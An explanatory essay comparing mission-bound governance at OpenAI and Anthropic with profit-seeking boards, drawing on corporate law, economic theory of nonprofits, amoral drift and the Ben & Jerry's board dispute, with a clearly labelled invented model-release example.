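# Whether nonprofit and public benefit governance can weigh the social benefits and costs of AI better than profit-seeking boards

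## What boards, nonprofits and public benefit corporations are

A board of directors is the small group with final authority over a corporation. At most large companies, shareholders elect the directors and expect them to run the business for the shareholders' financial return. Two leading AI developers are governed differently. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of the board. Both companies are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit corporations whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of other people and a stated public purpose.

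In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) trace these arrangements to a worry that AI developers who care only about profit will make unsafe choices whenever those choices are more profitable. On this theory, a board with a public mission could consider effects on the rest of the world that investors' representatives leave out. Critics reply that such a board is accountable to nobody, cannot measure what it is supposed to weigh, and gives in to pressure from investors, staff or rivals. The debate compares two kinds of board. A profit-seeking board is one that shareholders elect and expect to run the company for their financial return. A mission-bound board is the board of a nonprofit or public benefit corporation (PBC), or a body that appoints such a board, with a duty to a stated public purpose.

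### What a board decides, and for whom

Corporate law in the United States is state law, and most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* places the business and affairs of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. Directors normally act by majority vote. Their decisions include setting long-term plans and strategy and hiring and firing executives, according to the State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way*. Shareholders must also consent to some major transactions, but the online law textbook Open Casebook notes that they do not run the company, contrary to common belief.

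Managers, not directors, make most decisions about any particular AI model, such as what to train, how to test it and when to release it. A board usually influences those decisions indirectly, by picking the chief executive and setting the strategy, but it can also hold direct power over them. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, can halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, an advocacy campaign that followed the company's restructuring.

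Directors exercise these powers under fiduciary duties, which are the legal obligations of a person who manages affairs on someone else's behalf. Delaware directors have two, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what management gives them. Judges generally find a breach of this duty only when directors have been grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation rather than for their own gain, and forbids them to break the law in pursuit of profit.

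Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted with due care and in good faith. A director who wants to spend money on safety can nearly always describe the spending as good for the company in the long run.

Whom the duty protects matters more for AI. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe it only to the corporation and its stockholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein write that when safety and profit truly conflict, the prevailing norm puts shareholders' returns first, whatever leeway the courts allow in practice. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the norm with the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum,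 Gadinis said, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

### Benefits and costs that fall on outsiders

That sale affected Twitter's users, though they were not parties to it. Economists call such an effect an externality, which is a benefit or harm from a company's action that falls on people outside the transaction. The buyer and seller agree on a price without having to pay for harm to third parties or being paid for benefits to them.

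AI has both positive and negative externalities. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point to higher productivity and faster innovation among the benefits. For example, if a laboratory pays a developer a few thousand dollars for access to a model and uses it to find a new treatment, the developer receives only the fee, while most of the value goes to patients who never paid it anything. The same article also lists the danger that AI could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Most victims of such a weapon would be neither customers nor shareholders of the company whose model helped to build it.

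Some harms from AI are not externalities, because they fall on the company's own customers. A user who gets bad health advice from a chatbot chose to deal with the company and can stop, whereas a stranger whom the chatbot defames made no such choice. McDonnell and Rozenshtein mention both as small, local harms, but only the defamation falls outside the transaction.

A profit-seeking board has a financial reason to care about an externality only when it affects the company's finances, for instance through a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer. Otherwise the effect is real but doesn't appear in the company's accounts. The same is true of benefits, which are easy to overlook because most of the argument about AI companies is about harm.

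### Three legal forms

In an ordinary business corporation, the shareholders choose the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove them. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, for example, shareholders elected twelve directors, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026). But a charter can give one class of stock extra votes or the right to fill particular seats, so one person may in practice hold the shareholders' power. The profit also belongs to the shareholders. The board either pays it out, as when Meta (2026) declared a quarterly dividend of 52.5 cents a share, or keeps it in the business, where it should raise the value of the stock. A shareholder who believes that the directors have breached their duties can bring a derivative suit, a claim made on the corporation's behalf. In Delaware, a shareholder of an ordinary corporation needs no minimum holding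 to do so, according to Open Casebook. Such suits can run for years. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) informed Meta's shareholders of a proposed settlement in a suit with a 2018 case number.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It may earn a surplus, but it must put that money back into its stated purpose rather than distribute it to private owners. Some nonprofits have members who vote, but more typically the board is self-perpetuating, meaning that the directors choose their own successors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see a severe accountability problem here, since nobody outside the board can vote a director out and there are no shareholders to sue. Enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who supervises charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring before it went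 ahead in October 2025. A nonprofit also cannot raise money by selling stock, and training advanced AI models takes more capital than donors have been willing to give.

A PBC is a for-profit corporation whose shareholders elect the board and receive the profit, as in an ordinary corporation. But Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and one or more public benefits named in the company's charter. Had Twitter been a PBC, its directors might have had to consider more than the price. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement, not the other people whose interests the board must balance. To sue, shareholders must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

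More than 40 states offer the PBC, more generally called the benefit corporation, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, an annual survey from New York University. The survey confirmed close to 7,000 such companies, but it omits many states, including Delaware, because they publish no usable list. It also warns against the common mistake of confusing benefit corporations with "B Corps", which are companies of any legal form certified by a private nonprofit called B Lab. The few PBCs that trade on a stock exchange include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, both far smaller than an AI developer worth a trillion dollars.

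OpenAI combines two of these forms. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can replace every director of OpenAI Group PBC, in which outside investors own shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic is a PBC with no nonprofit parent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, holds a special share that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), published when the shares began trading in November.

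Their main American rivals are ordinary corporations, including Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, whose shareholders elect its directors under its *Corporate Governance Guidelines*. SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its public share offering, describes it as a Texas corporation without mentioning a public benefit. Musk's shares carry enough votes to elect the whole board, so an ordinary legal form does not guarantee oversight by outside investors.

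### An invented release decision

The following example and its figures, which are in billions of dollars, are invented. A developer has finished a new model, and its board must choose between releasing it now and testing it for another two months.

Releasing now earns the company 2.0 in profit and gives outsiders benefits worth 3.0. It also carries a 1% chance of an accident or misuse that does 400 of harm, all of it to outsiders. Multiplying the harm by its probability gives an expected harm of 4.0. Society as a whole, including the company's owners, therefore has an expected net gain of 1.0 (2.0 + 3.0 − 4.0).

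Testing first lets a rival take some of the customers and delays the benefits to people, so profit falls to 1.5 and the benefit to outsiders falls to 2.4. But the engineers find and fix some faults, which lowers the chance of the disaster to 0.4%. Expected harm is then 1.6, and society gains a net 2.3.

A board that counts only profit compares 2.0 with 1.5 and releases now. Its directors can make this choice without being reckless or dishonest. Their arithmetic is correct but leaves out two of the three columns, so society ends up 1.3 worse off than it could have been.

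Now suppose everything is the same except that the model is much safer to begin with, so the chance of disaster is 0.1% if it is released immediately and 0.04% if it is tested first.

| Choice | Profit | Benefit to outsiders | Expected harm | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, 1% risk | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Test first, 0.4% risk | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Release now, 0.1% risk | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
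| Test first, 0.04% risk | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.16 | 3.74 |

Releasing now is the better choice by 0.86. A board that counts only harms would wrongly wait, because waiting reduces the harm from 0.4 to 0.16. Taken literally, its rule would forbid ever releasing a model, since an unreleased model does the public no harm, even though the public would also lose the model's benefits. The profit-seeking board makes the right choice here, but only because the more profitable option is also better for the public. It would wrongly hold back a model that would lose a little money and do outsiders a great deal of good.

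A public mission alone does not make a board weigh social benefits and costs. To do that, the board has to include the 3.0, the 400 and the profit in the same calculation and be willing to act on the result, whatever it is.

The decision also depends heavily on the board's estimate of the initial probability of disaster. Two months of delay cost 1.1 in lost profit and lost benefits, and testing removes three-fifths of the risk. Testing is therefore worth the delay when three-fifths of the initial probability, times 400, exceeds 1.1, which happens when the probability is above roughly 0.46%. A board that believes the risk is 0.3% should release, and one that believes it is 0.6% should wait. The directors will rarely learn from events which belief was right, because at either probability the disaster fails to happen more than 99 times in 100.

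The example favours the mission-bound side by assuming that the company pays nothing towards the 400. If courts or regulators would make it pay for a large enough part of the harm, a board that cared only about money would also have a reason to test.

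## The case that a public mission lets a board count costs and benefits to outsiders

The case for mission-bound boards begins with doubt that governments will make AI developers pay for the harm they do to outsiders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein give several reasons for this doubt. Regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate, and the gap may be wider than usual in a field that changes so quickly. Companies can more easily capture officials who do not understand the risks or do not take them seriously. A developer that dislikes one country's rules can do its research in another. Governments also want AI for military purposes, so they may be reluctant to restrain it.

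Where regulation falls short, restraint has to come from inside the companies, but under the norm of putting shareholders first, companies choose profit when it conflicts with safety. McDonnell and Rozenshtein do not think that becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes much. PBC status relies on a statement of purpose, fiduciary duties and disclosure, and managers can claim to serve the public while they pursue profit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see more promise in OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements, because these change who picks the directors. Investors who cannot vote out the people in control have fewer ways to punish them for an expensive precaution.

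McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that boards with a public mission might be too cautious and delay large benefits, but they think a slower path may be worth it if it makes an existential disaster less likely. They wrote this when OpenAI still capped its investors' returns, which it no longer does.

### Weaker profit incentives

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed the theory of contract failure, which is still the leading economic theory of nonprofit business. According to *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025), buyers of some services, such as hospital care, nursing homes and education, cannot easily judge what they are getting or bargain over it. A patient in an emergency, for example, does not compare hospitals. A for-profit seller can cut quality unnoticed, and its owners keep the savings. A nonprofit's managers are not allowed to pay themselves the surplus,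 so they gain less by cheating and buyers have a reason to trust them.

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned this idea into a mathematical model. A customer pays in advance, and the entrepreneur then chooses a level of quality that no court can verify. Parents, for instance, pay a school's fees before they know how good the teachers will be. Lower quality saves money but harms the entrepreneur's reputation or troubles her conscience. The owner of a for-profit firm keeps the whole saving as cash, while the founder of a nonprofit can take it only as perks, such as a better office or longer holidays, which she values less.

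Suppose a school can save $100 by hiring a worse teacher, but doing so would trouble its founder as much as losing $80. If she owns the school, she gains $20 on balance and hires the worse teacher. If the school is a nonprofit, she can take the saving only as perks. If a dollar of perks is worth 60 cents to her, the saving is worth $60, less than the $80, so she hires the better teacher.

The general result has the same logic. If *c′(q)* is the cost of a little more quality, *b* is the entrepreneur's loss in reputation or conscience from providing a little less, and *δ* is the value to her of a dollar of perks, then the for-profit owner chooses the quality at which *c′(q)* = *b*, and the nonprofit founder chooses the quality at which *δc′(q)* = *b*. Since *δ* is less than 1 and each improvement costs more than the one before, the nonprofit's quality is higher. Even an entirely selfish founder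 may choose the nonprofit form, because customers will pay more for quality they can trust.

This argument extends only partly to third parties. An executive deciding whether to release an AI model without more testing has less to gain from haste if she cannot keep the profit, so any concern she has for strangers counts for more. But Glaeser and Shleifer's entrepreneur adopts the nonprofit form because customers, employees or donors reward her for it. The people whom a misused model might harm pay its developer nothing under any legal form, so a founder will give up her claim to the profit for their sake only if she already cares about them.

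Weak profit incentives have another drawback when an organization's work benefits outsiders. They make a manager care less about money without making her care more about other people. A manager who cannot keep the profit has less reason to cut corners, but also less reason to work hard at getting a useful product to more people.

The theory is also harder to apply to an industry with as much money as AI. Glaeser and Shleifer find that the nonprofit form becomes less attractive as profits rise, because the founder must take more money as perks she hardly values. They add that the form reassures customers only if the founder cannot later convert the firm and collect the profits. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, against $1.2 billion a year earlier. A founder who gives up a share of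 that sacrifices much more than one who gives up a school's surplus.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has made that sacrifice in full, since both have investors who share in the profits. Only the bodies at the top, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust, resemble the nonprofit in the model. Glaeser and Shleifer do allow for such a design, and observe that nonprofits often choose board members who have no use for perks, which strengthens the effect. But the executives and staff below those bodies can own shares, and their incentives are as strong as at any other technology company.

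Scholars disagree about whether contract failure explains even the nonprofits that serve customers. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that it helps explain nonprofits that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended Glaeser and Shleifer's model to repeated dealings and found that entrepreneurs prefer the for-profit form when they can sustain a reputation. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy.

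Nonprofits control successful makers of beer, sweets and furniture, whose quality customers can judge for themselves. Hwang and Lund argue that a shared purpose motivates managers and staff at such companies, and so partly replaces the monitoring that shareholders do elsewhere. Anthropic is their opening example. If they are right, a company can be well run without shareholders in control, which removes one objection to mission-bound boards. But the company may still not treat outsiders well, because the purpose its staff share can just as easily be making an excellent product as benefiting the public.

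### How companies lose their social commitments

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, explain how a company that begins with good intentions may abandon them. They start from Milton Friedman's 1970 argument that companies should make money, within the law and ethical custom, and leave social causes to individuals and governments. On this view, a shareholder who dislikes what a company does can use her share of the profit to put it right.

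Hart and Zingales reply that leaving social goals to shareholders works only if they can undo a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders could spend their dividends on campaigning for gun control, but it might be more efficient for Walmart not to sell the magazines. The point is stronger with AI, because if a model helped someone start a pandemic, the developer's shareholders could not reverse it with their dividends, however large.

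Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman about charitable giving, however, because shareholders can give the money away themselves. A foundation that owned a block of ordinary Google shares could make the same grants as the OpenAI Foundation. Control by a mission-bound board adds something only for decisions that nobody outside the company can make or reverse, such as when to release a model.

The next step of the argument concerns takeovers. Hart and Zingales give an example of a choice between $100 of profit with no pollution and $150 of profit with $60 of pollution damage. The clean option is better for society, by $100 to $90. Suppose that a company faces this choice and that its shareholders care about people outside it, though less than about themselves. A shareholder who counts each dollar of damage to others as *λ* dollars will vote for the clean option if 100 is greater than 150 − 60*λ*,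 or when *λ* is greater than five-sixths. If most shareholders have a *λ* that high, the board runs the company clean, and its shares are worth $100 in total.

A bidder who cares only about money now offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at $120. (The bidder's prices here are invented.) He says that he will run it dirty, and that once he has more than half the shares he will force out the remaining holders at a price based on $110. A small shareholder reasons as follows:

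1. If the bid fails, she will have sold at 120 and can buy back at 100.
2. If the bid succeeds, she gets 120 by selling now and 110 by waiting.
3. Her few shares will almost certainly not decide the result, so she does not feel responsible for the pollution.

She sells, and so does everyone else. The bid succeeds even though most shareholders would have voted against it, and the bidder pays 120 for a company worth 150 to him.

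A public-spirited bidder would lose money by buying a dirty company to clean it up, because it would pay 150 for a company worth 100 once clean. Takeovers therefore turn clean companies dirty, but not the reverse. Directors who want to keep their jobs can anticipate this, which gives them a reason to run the company dirty themselves. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift, the tendency of companies with social commitments to shed them under market pressure.

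The same arithmetic applies to benefits. A company that earns 100 while giving outsiders something worth 60, but could earn 150 by giving them nothing, is just as tempting to a bidder. A developer would be in this position if it gave disease researchers cheap access to a model it could sell to them at a high price.

The drift works through shareholders' power to sell control, so a founder can try to stop it by taking that power away. Hart and Zingales note that she can stagger the directors' terms, which makes a hostile bid harder, or keep shares with extra votes, as the founders of Google and Facebook did. She can write the clean policy into the charter, but nobody can describe every future decision in advance. A general mission statement avoids that problem, but courts defer so much to directors that Hart and Zingales doubt anyone could enforce it, and they have the same doubt about benefit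 corporations. She can also appoint a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors, and perhaps give a charitable foundation a large block of shares, as at the Danish brewer Carlsberg. OpenAI has done both.

Hart and Zingales are themselves lukewarm about that solution. They argue that a self-perpetuating board suits a charity because most of a charity's decisions are about who should get the money. A business also needs someone who can remove bad managers, and an entrenched board prevents their removal. Hart and Zingales would rather let shareholders vote on policy.

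Hart and Zingales also think takeovers are less of a threat than they once were. Delaware courts have made it very hard for a bidder to pay shareholders who sell late much less than those who sell early, and companies' current defences in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote. The remaining drift comes from directors and fund managers who believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

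The takeover argument is even weaker for AI companies. The founders of SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes, so a hostile bidder has little chance there. If those companies put profit first, fear of a takeover is not the reason. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes the pressure to pursue profit at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly to staff and suppliers with a stake in future profits. Hart and Zingales give a good reason to shield a public-spirited board from its shareholders, but others, such as staff and suppliers, can also push it to put profit first.

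### The reasons Anthropic and OpenAI give

Of the two companies, Anthropic makes the argument closer to the economists'. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in September 2023, starts from the point that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect what a deal costs them, while the general public cannot. Anthropic expected AI to create "unprecedentedly large externalities", good and bad, before laws and social norms caught up. Its status as a public benefit corporation let directors weigh these effects but left them answerable only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder, a trust with votes but almost no financial interest.

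Anthropic expected profit and public benefit to conflict in few daily decisions, and it expected the trustees to stay out of those decisions. The trust was meant for rare decisions with extreme stakes, where it could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test a model carefully for catastrophic risks rather than rush to be first to market.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, add in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. That belief may be correct, but it makes the mission harder to enforce, because if commercial success counts as a safety measure, directors can defend almost any profitable decision as a service to humanity.

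Anthropic's prospectus for its 2026 share offering puts more weight on the founders than its 2023 rationale did, which relied on trustees with no money at stake. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the prospectus calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that the company's decisions may conflict with their financial interests even in the long term. Because the founders have a great deal of money at stake, the case for trusting them has to rest on their character and on a pledge to give 80% of their equity to charity.

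OpenAI's explanations have had more to do with money. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and it added a for-profit arm in 2019 after donations fell short. In December 2024 it said it wanted to choose the structure that would best serve its mission in the long run, make the nonprofit self-sustaining, and give each arm a clear job (OpenAI, 2024). The following year it said it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after discussions with civic leaders and two state attorneys general. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says this control keeps the mission at the centre, while the PBC form is meant to ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together.

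The restructuring of October 2025 gave the OpenAI Foundation 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI presents this as a way to align long-term incentives. It also gives the nonprofit a strong financial reason to want a higher share price, the kind of interest Anthropic's lawyers kept away from its trustees. The Foundation's directors cannot keep the gain for themselves, so by Glaeser and Shleifer's logic it should tempt them less than it would an investor, but they may still want it badly for the good they could do with it.

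### Four conditions

Both companies rely on mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who can override investors for the sake of the mission. The guardians can improve on a profit-seeking board only if four conditions hold.

Removing directors' financial stake gives them one less reason to neglect outsiders, but they still need a motive to serve the mission. Whether they serve it depends a lot on who appointed them and whom they appoint next. Hart and Zingales think charitable foundations mostly stay true to their founders' wishes, though they name the Ford Foundation as an exception.

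The guardians also need the power to replace the executives or block a decision, and what they do must not be reversed afterwards. They need information too, which at both companies comes largely from the managers they are supposed to check. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's trustees may ask for whatever they reasonably need, but that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

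A board with good intentions and power can still do damage if it can't judge the effects of its decisions. As the invented release decision showed, a small error in estimating the chance of disaster can lead to the wrong choice. Customers and shareholders soon let a profit-seeking board know when it has misjudged its market, but a mission-bound board gets no such warning when it misjudges a remote danger, and its insulation from investors also shields it from correction. McDonnell and Rozenshtein list a misguided understanding of the mission among the failures that are hard to remedy in such a board.

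Finally, rivals must not undo the choice. McDonnell and Rozenshtein write that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic does no good if Microsoft or Google races ahead. Hart and Zingales describe a similar problem with two competing companies, one of them already dirty. If the other stays clean, its higher costs may lose it the whole market, and its rival may then do a great deal of damage. If it turns dirty, it makes money and may do less damage than the rival would have done. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that somebody else would otherwise do. For an AI developer, the answer depends partly on how many of the people who would have used or misused its model turn to a competitor's while it waits.

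## The case that mission-bound boards do too little or too much

Critics disagree about how mission-bound boards go wrong. Most expect them to do too little, giving way whenever the mission would cost serious money. A newer criticism is that they may do too much, using their freedom from investors in ways that hurt the company and even the mission. Both criticisms arise because nobody outside the board can reliably hold it to its task.

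### Investors, staff and suppliers

The law professor Roberto Tallarita published *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. In a follow-up essay in 2024, Tallarita argued that investors are unlikely to provide the enormous sums AI companies need without control rights in return. A founder can refuse such terms, but investors may then put their money elsewhere. According to a review of the 2023 article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Tallarita expects a company whose contracts truly prevented it from pursuing profit to raise less capital than rivals that stay vague on the point.

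Investors can also get around a strict board without voting by hiring the company's staff, because much of an AI company's value lies in what its staff know. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023, which Tallarita compared to buying the company without paying its shareholders.

Even a board that withstood this pressure might neglect its mission, and Tallarita asks who would stop it. A contract could forbid the company from granting stock options to executives, for instance, but it could not specify whom to appoint to the board next or when to fire the chief executive. Tallarita also thinks state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly. This argument is more convincing for routine supervision than for big public decisions such as OpenAI's restructuring, which two attorneys general reviewed at length.

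Tallarita would give outsiders the legal power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission, although he concedes that the problem may have no solution. He also wants directors who see the risks of AI differently from the people building it. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) suggests that, by that standard, the board that fired Altman may have had too many AI experts.

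*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls staff and suppliers with large stakes in the company's future profits "superstakeholders". An employee on a plain salary gains little if a risky plan succeeds and may lose her job if it fails, so she has some reason to prefer caution. Owning shares reverses that incentive. In the invented release decision, two more months of testing cost the company $0.5 billion in profit. An engineer who owns a ten-thousandth of the company bears $50,000 of that cost, while one who earns only a salary loses nothing. The gains at OpenAI were much bigger than that example suggests. In February 2024 its staff could sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

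Superstakeholders are also harder to resist than shareholders, because the company cannot operate without them. Observers believe that a substantial part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was in cloud computing credits. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. Taking votes away from shareholders does not reduce this power. The chapter speculates that OpenAI's board misjudged Microsoft's power in 2023.

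One remedy would be to tie staff pay to safety, with employees receiving more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But a board that had already drifted from its mission could manipulate the results, so the chapter suggests that an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, measure safety instead. Some dangers may also take far longer than three years to appear, but few recruits would accept waiting a decade for their shares.

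The company could instead borrow the money and pay staff in cash. Legal scholars have proposed bonds that the company would not have to repay if it met its social goals, and low-interest loans that would convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. Either would cost the existing shareholders money if the company drifted from its mission. But it would be hard to find enough lenders willing to accept a poor return for the sake of the mission.

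The superstakeholder argument explains why formal control may not be enough, but it assumes that staff mostly want profit. Staff who believed in the mission could threaten to leave if the board betrayed it, and that threat would be just as powerful. The role of money in 2023 is also unclear. OpenAI's employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, but they may also have trusted Altman more than a board that gave them little explanation.

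Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, extend the criticism to any company that combines investors with a public mission. Treating AI as a source of public knowledge, they argue that for-profit companies grow well but may degrade that knowledge, while nonprofits keep to their mission but struggle to raise capital. They argue that hybrids such as OpenAI have the weaknesses of both, and that nobody can enforce the promises hybrids make. They call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic" because these directors usually lack shareholders' backing or financial leverage. This is too strong as a description of legal powers, since the OpenAI Foundation can replace directors and halt a release. It is better understood as a prediction that directors without allies will not dare to use such powers.

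### Agents without principals

Fried and Reiter (2026) make the opposite criticism in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They agree that guardians may do too little, but they think other scholars have overlooked the danger of guardians who act boldly but make bad decisions.

Fried and Reiter use the economists' idea of an agent, someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. A director of an ordinary company is the shareholders' agent. They can replace her, and they can tie her pay to the share price, a rough measure of her performance. A mission guardian has no principal in this sense. Humanity cannot vote her out, and "benefit humanity" is too open-ended a goal to tie her pay to. This is why Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals".

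An agent like this may be lazy or timid. She may also pursue a personal cause, misjudge her own power or refuse to back down from a mistake. If her decision hurts investors but advances the mission, the arrangement may have worked as its founders intended. Fried and Reiter use "double trouble" only for a decision that harms or endangers investors and also produces the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

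By one count, only three companies have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The count excludes companies with a mission but no outside investors, such as the clothing company Patagonia, and companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling trust or foundation depends on their profits.

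### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive politics as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to divide control of its new subsidiary.

Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept charge of finance and operations. It also filled two of the eleven seats on the subsidiary's board. Independent directors held the other nine seats and chose their own successors, and only their fellow independents could remove them. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the brand's integrity, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. The founding documents described the mission as "progressive"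 and "nonpartisan" and listed its priorities, including sustainability, charitable giving and opposition to a growth hormone for cows.

For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board released flavours to support causes such as action on climate change. By its own account, it also stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, arguing that the closure would devastate the local economy. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not do so until 2022.

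This peace ended in a dispute over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence since the late 1980s, including in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. In about 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and in 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Israeli law made it hard to end sales only in the settlements, because a company that sells in Israel may not refuse customers based on where they live.

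In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that Zinger's licence would end in December 2022. The statement said the company would stop selling ice cream in the occupied territories but stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Against the board's wishes, the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had added the promise to stay in Israel, and the board publicly disowned it.

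The announcement led to boycotts of both companies and to several lawsuits. At least half a dozen American states, many with laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone had held $111 million of Unilever's shares. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

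Neither figure measures only the damage the directors did. Unilever published disappointing results at about the time of the announcement, as Fried and Reiter note, and investors were worried about its rising costs. A longer period includes more unrelated news. Other events may also have contributed to the departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, who announced his retirement in September 2022. He had made a failed bid for a large health business, and an activist investor had joined Unilever's board.

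In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. His contract as a licensee had been about to end, but he now owned the business there and the board could not remove him. The directors sued Unilever the next month. In a settlement that December they obtained $5 million for human rights groups and a promise to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, but they did not recover the Israeli business.

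They sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and statements about Israel. By then Unilever had announced that it would spin off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which it did in December 2025. Unilever said it wanted to regain shareholders' confidence, but Fried and Reiter think it may also have wanted to get rid of the directors. The new parent imposed a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. The former directors were challenging the changes in court in 2026.

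Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Court filings and news reports support the paper's account of the main events, but its judgement that the directors failed completely is more open to argument. Ben & Jerry's itself no longer licenses its ice cream in the territories, and the directors did win money for causes they supported. Fried and Reiter also suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

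The case supports the claim that guardians can depart from their mission without anyone being able to correct them. None of the priorities listed in 2000 concerned Israel, and a position on that conflict is hard to call nonpartisan. Although Unilever was the sole owner, it had no obvious way to replace the directors, and the parties fought for more than four years.

The Ben & Jerry's dispute is weaker evidence that guardians should have less power. The directors failed to end the sales largely because Unilever controlled the subsidiary's operations and could transfer the business to Zinger. They had too little power to win the dispute they started. One could conclude either that investors should be able to remove guardians or that guardians need full control. A board that could stop an AI model's release but could not keep managers from reversing its decision would be in a similar position.

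### How much three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter's other example of double trouble is the attempt to fire Altman, which put OpenAI's investors at risk and ended with Altman in charge and most of the directors gone. So the only two companies whose investors could not dismiss the guardians have both had a public crisis, while Anthropic, whose shareholders can end its trust by a large enough majority, has not.

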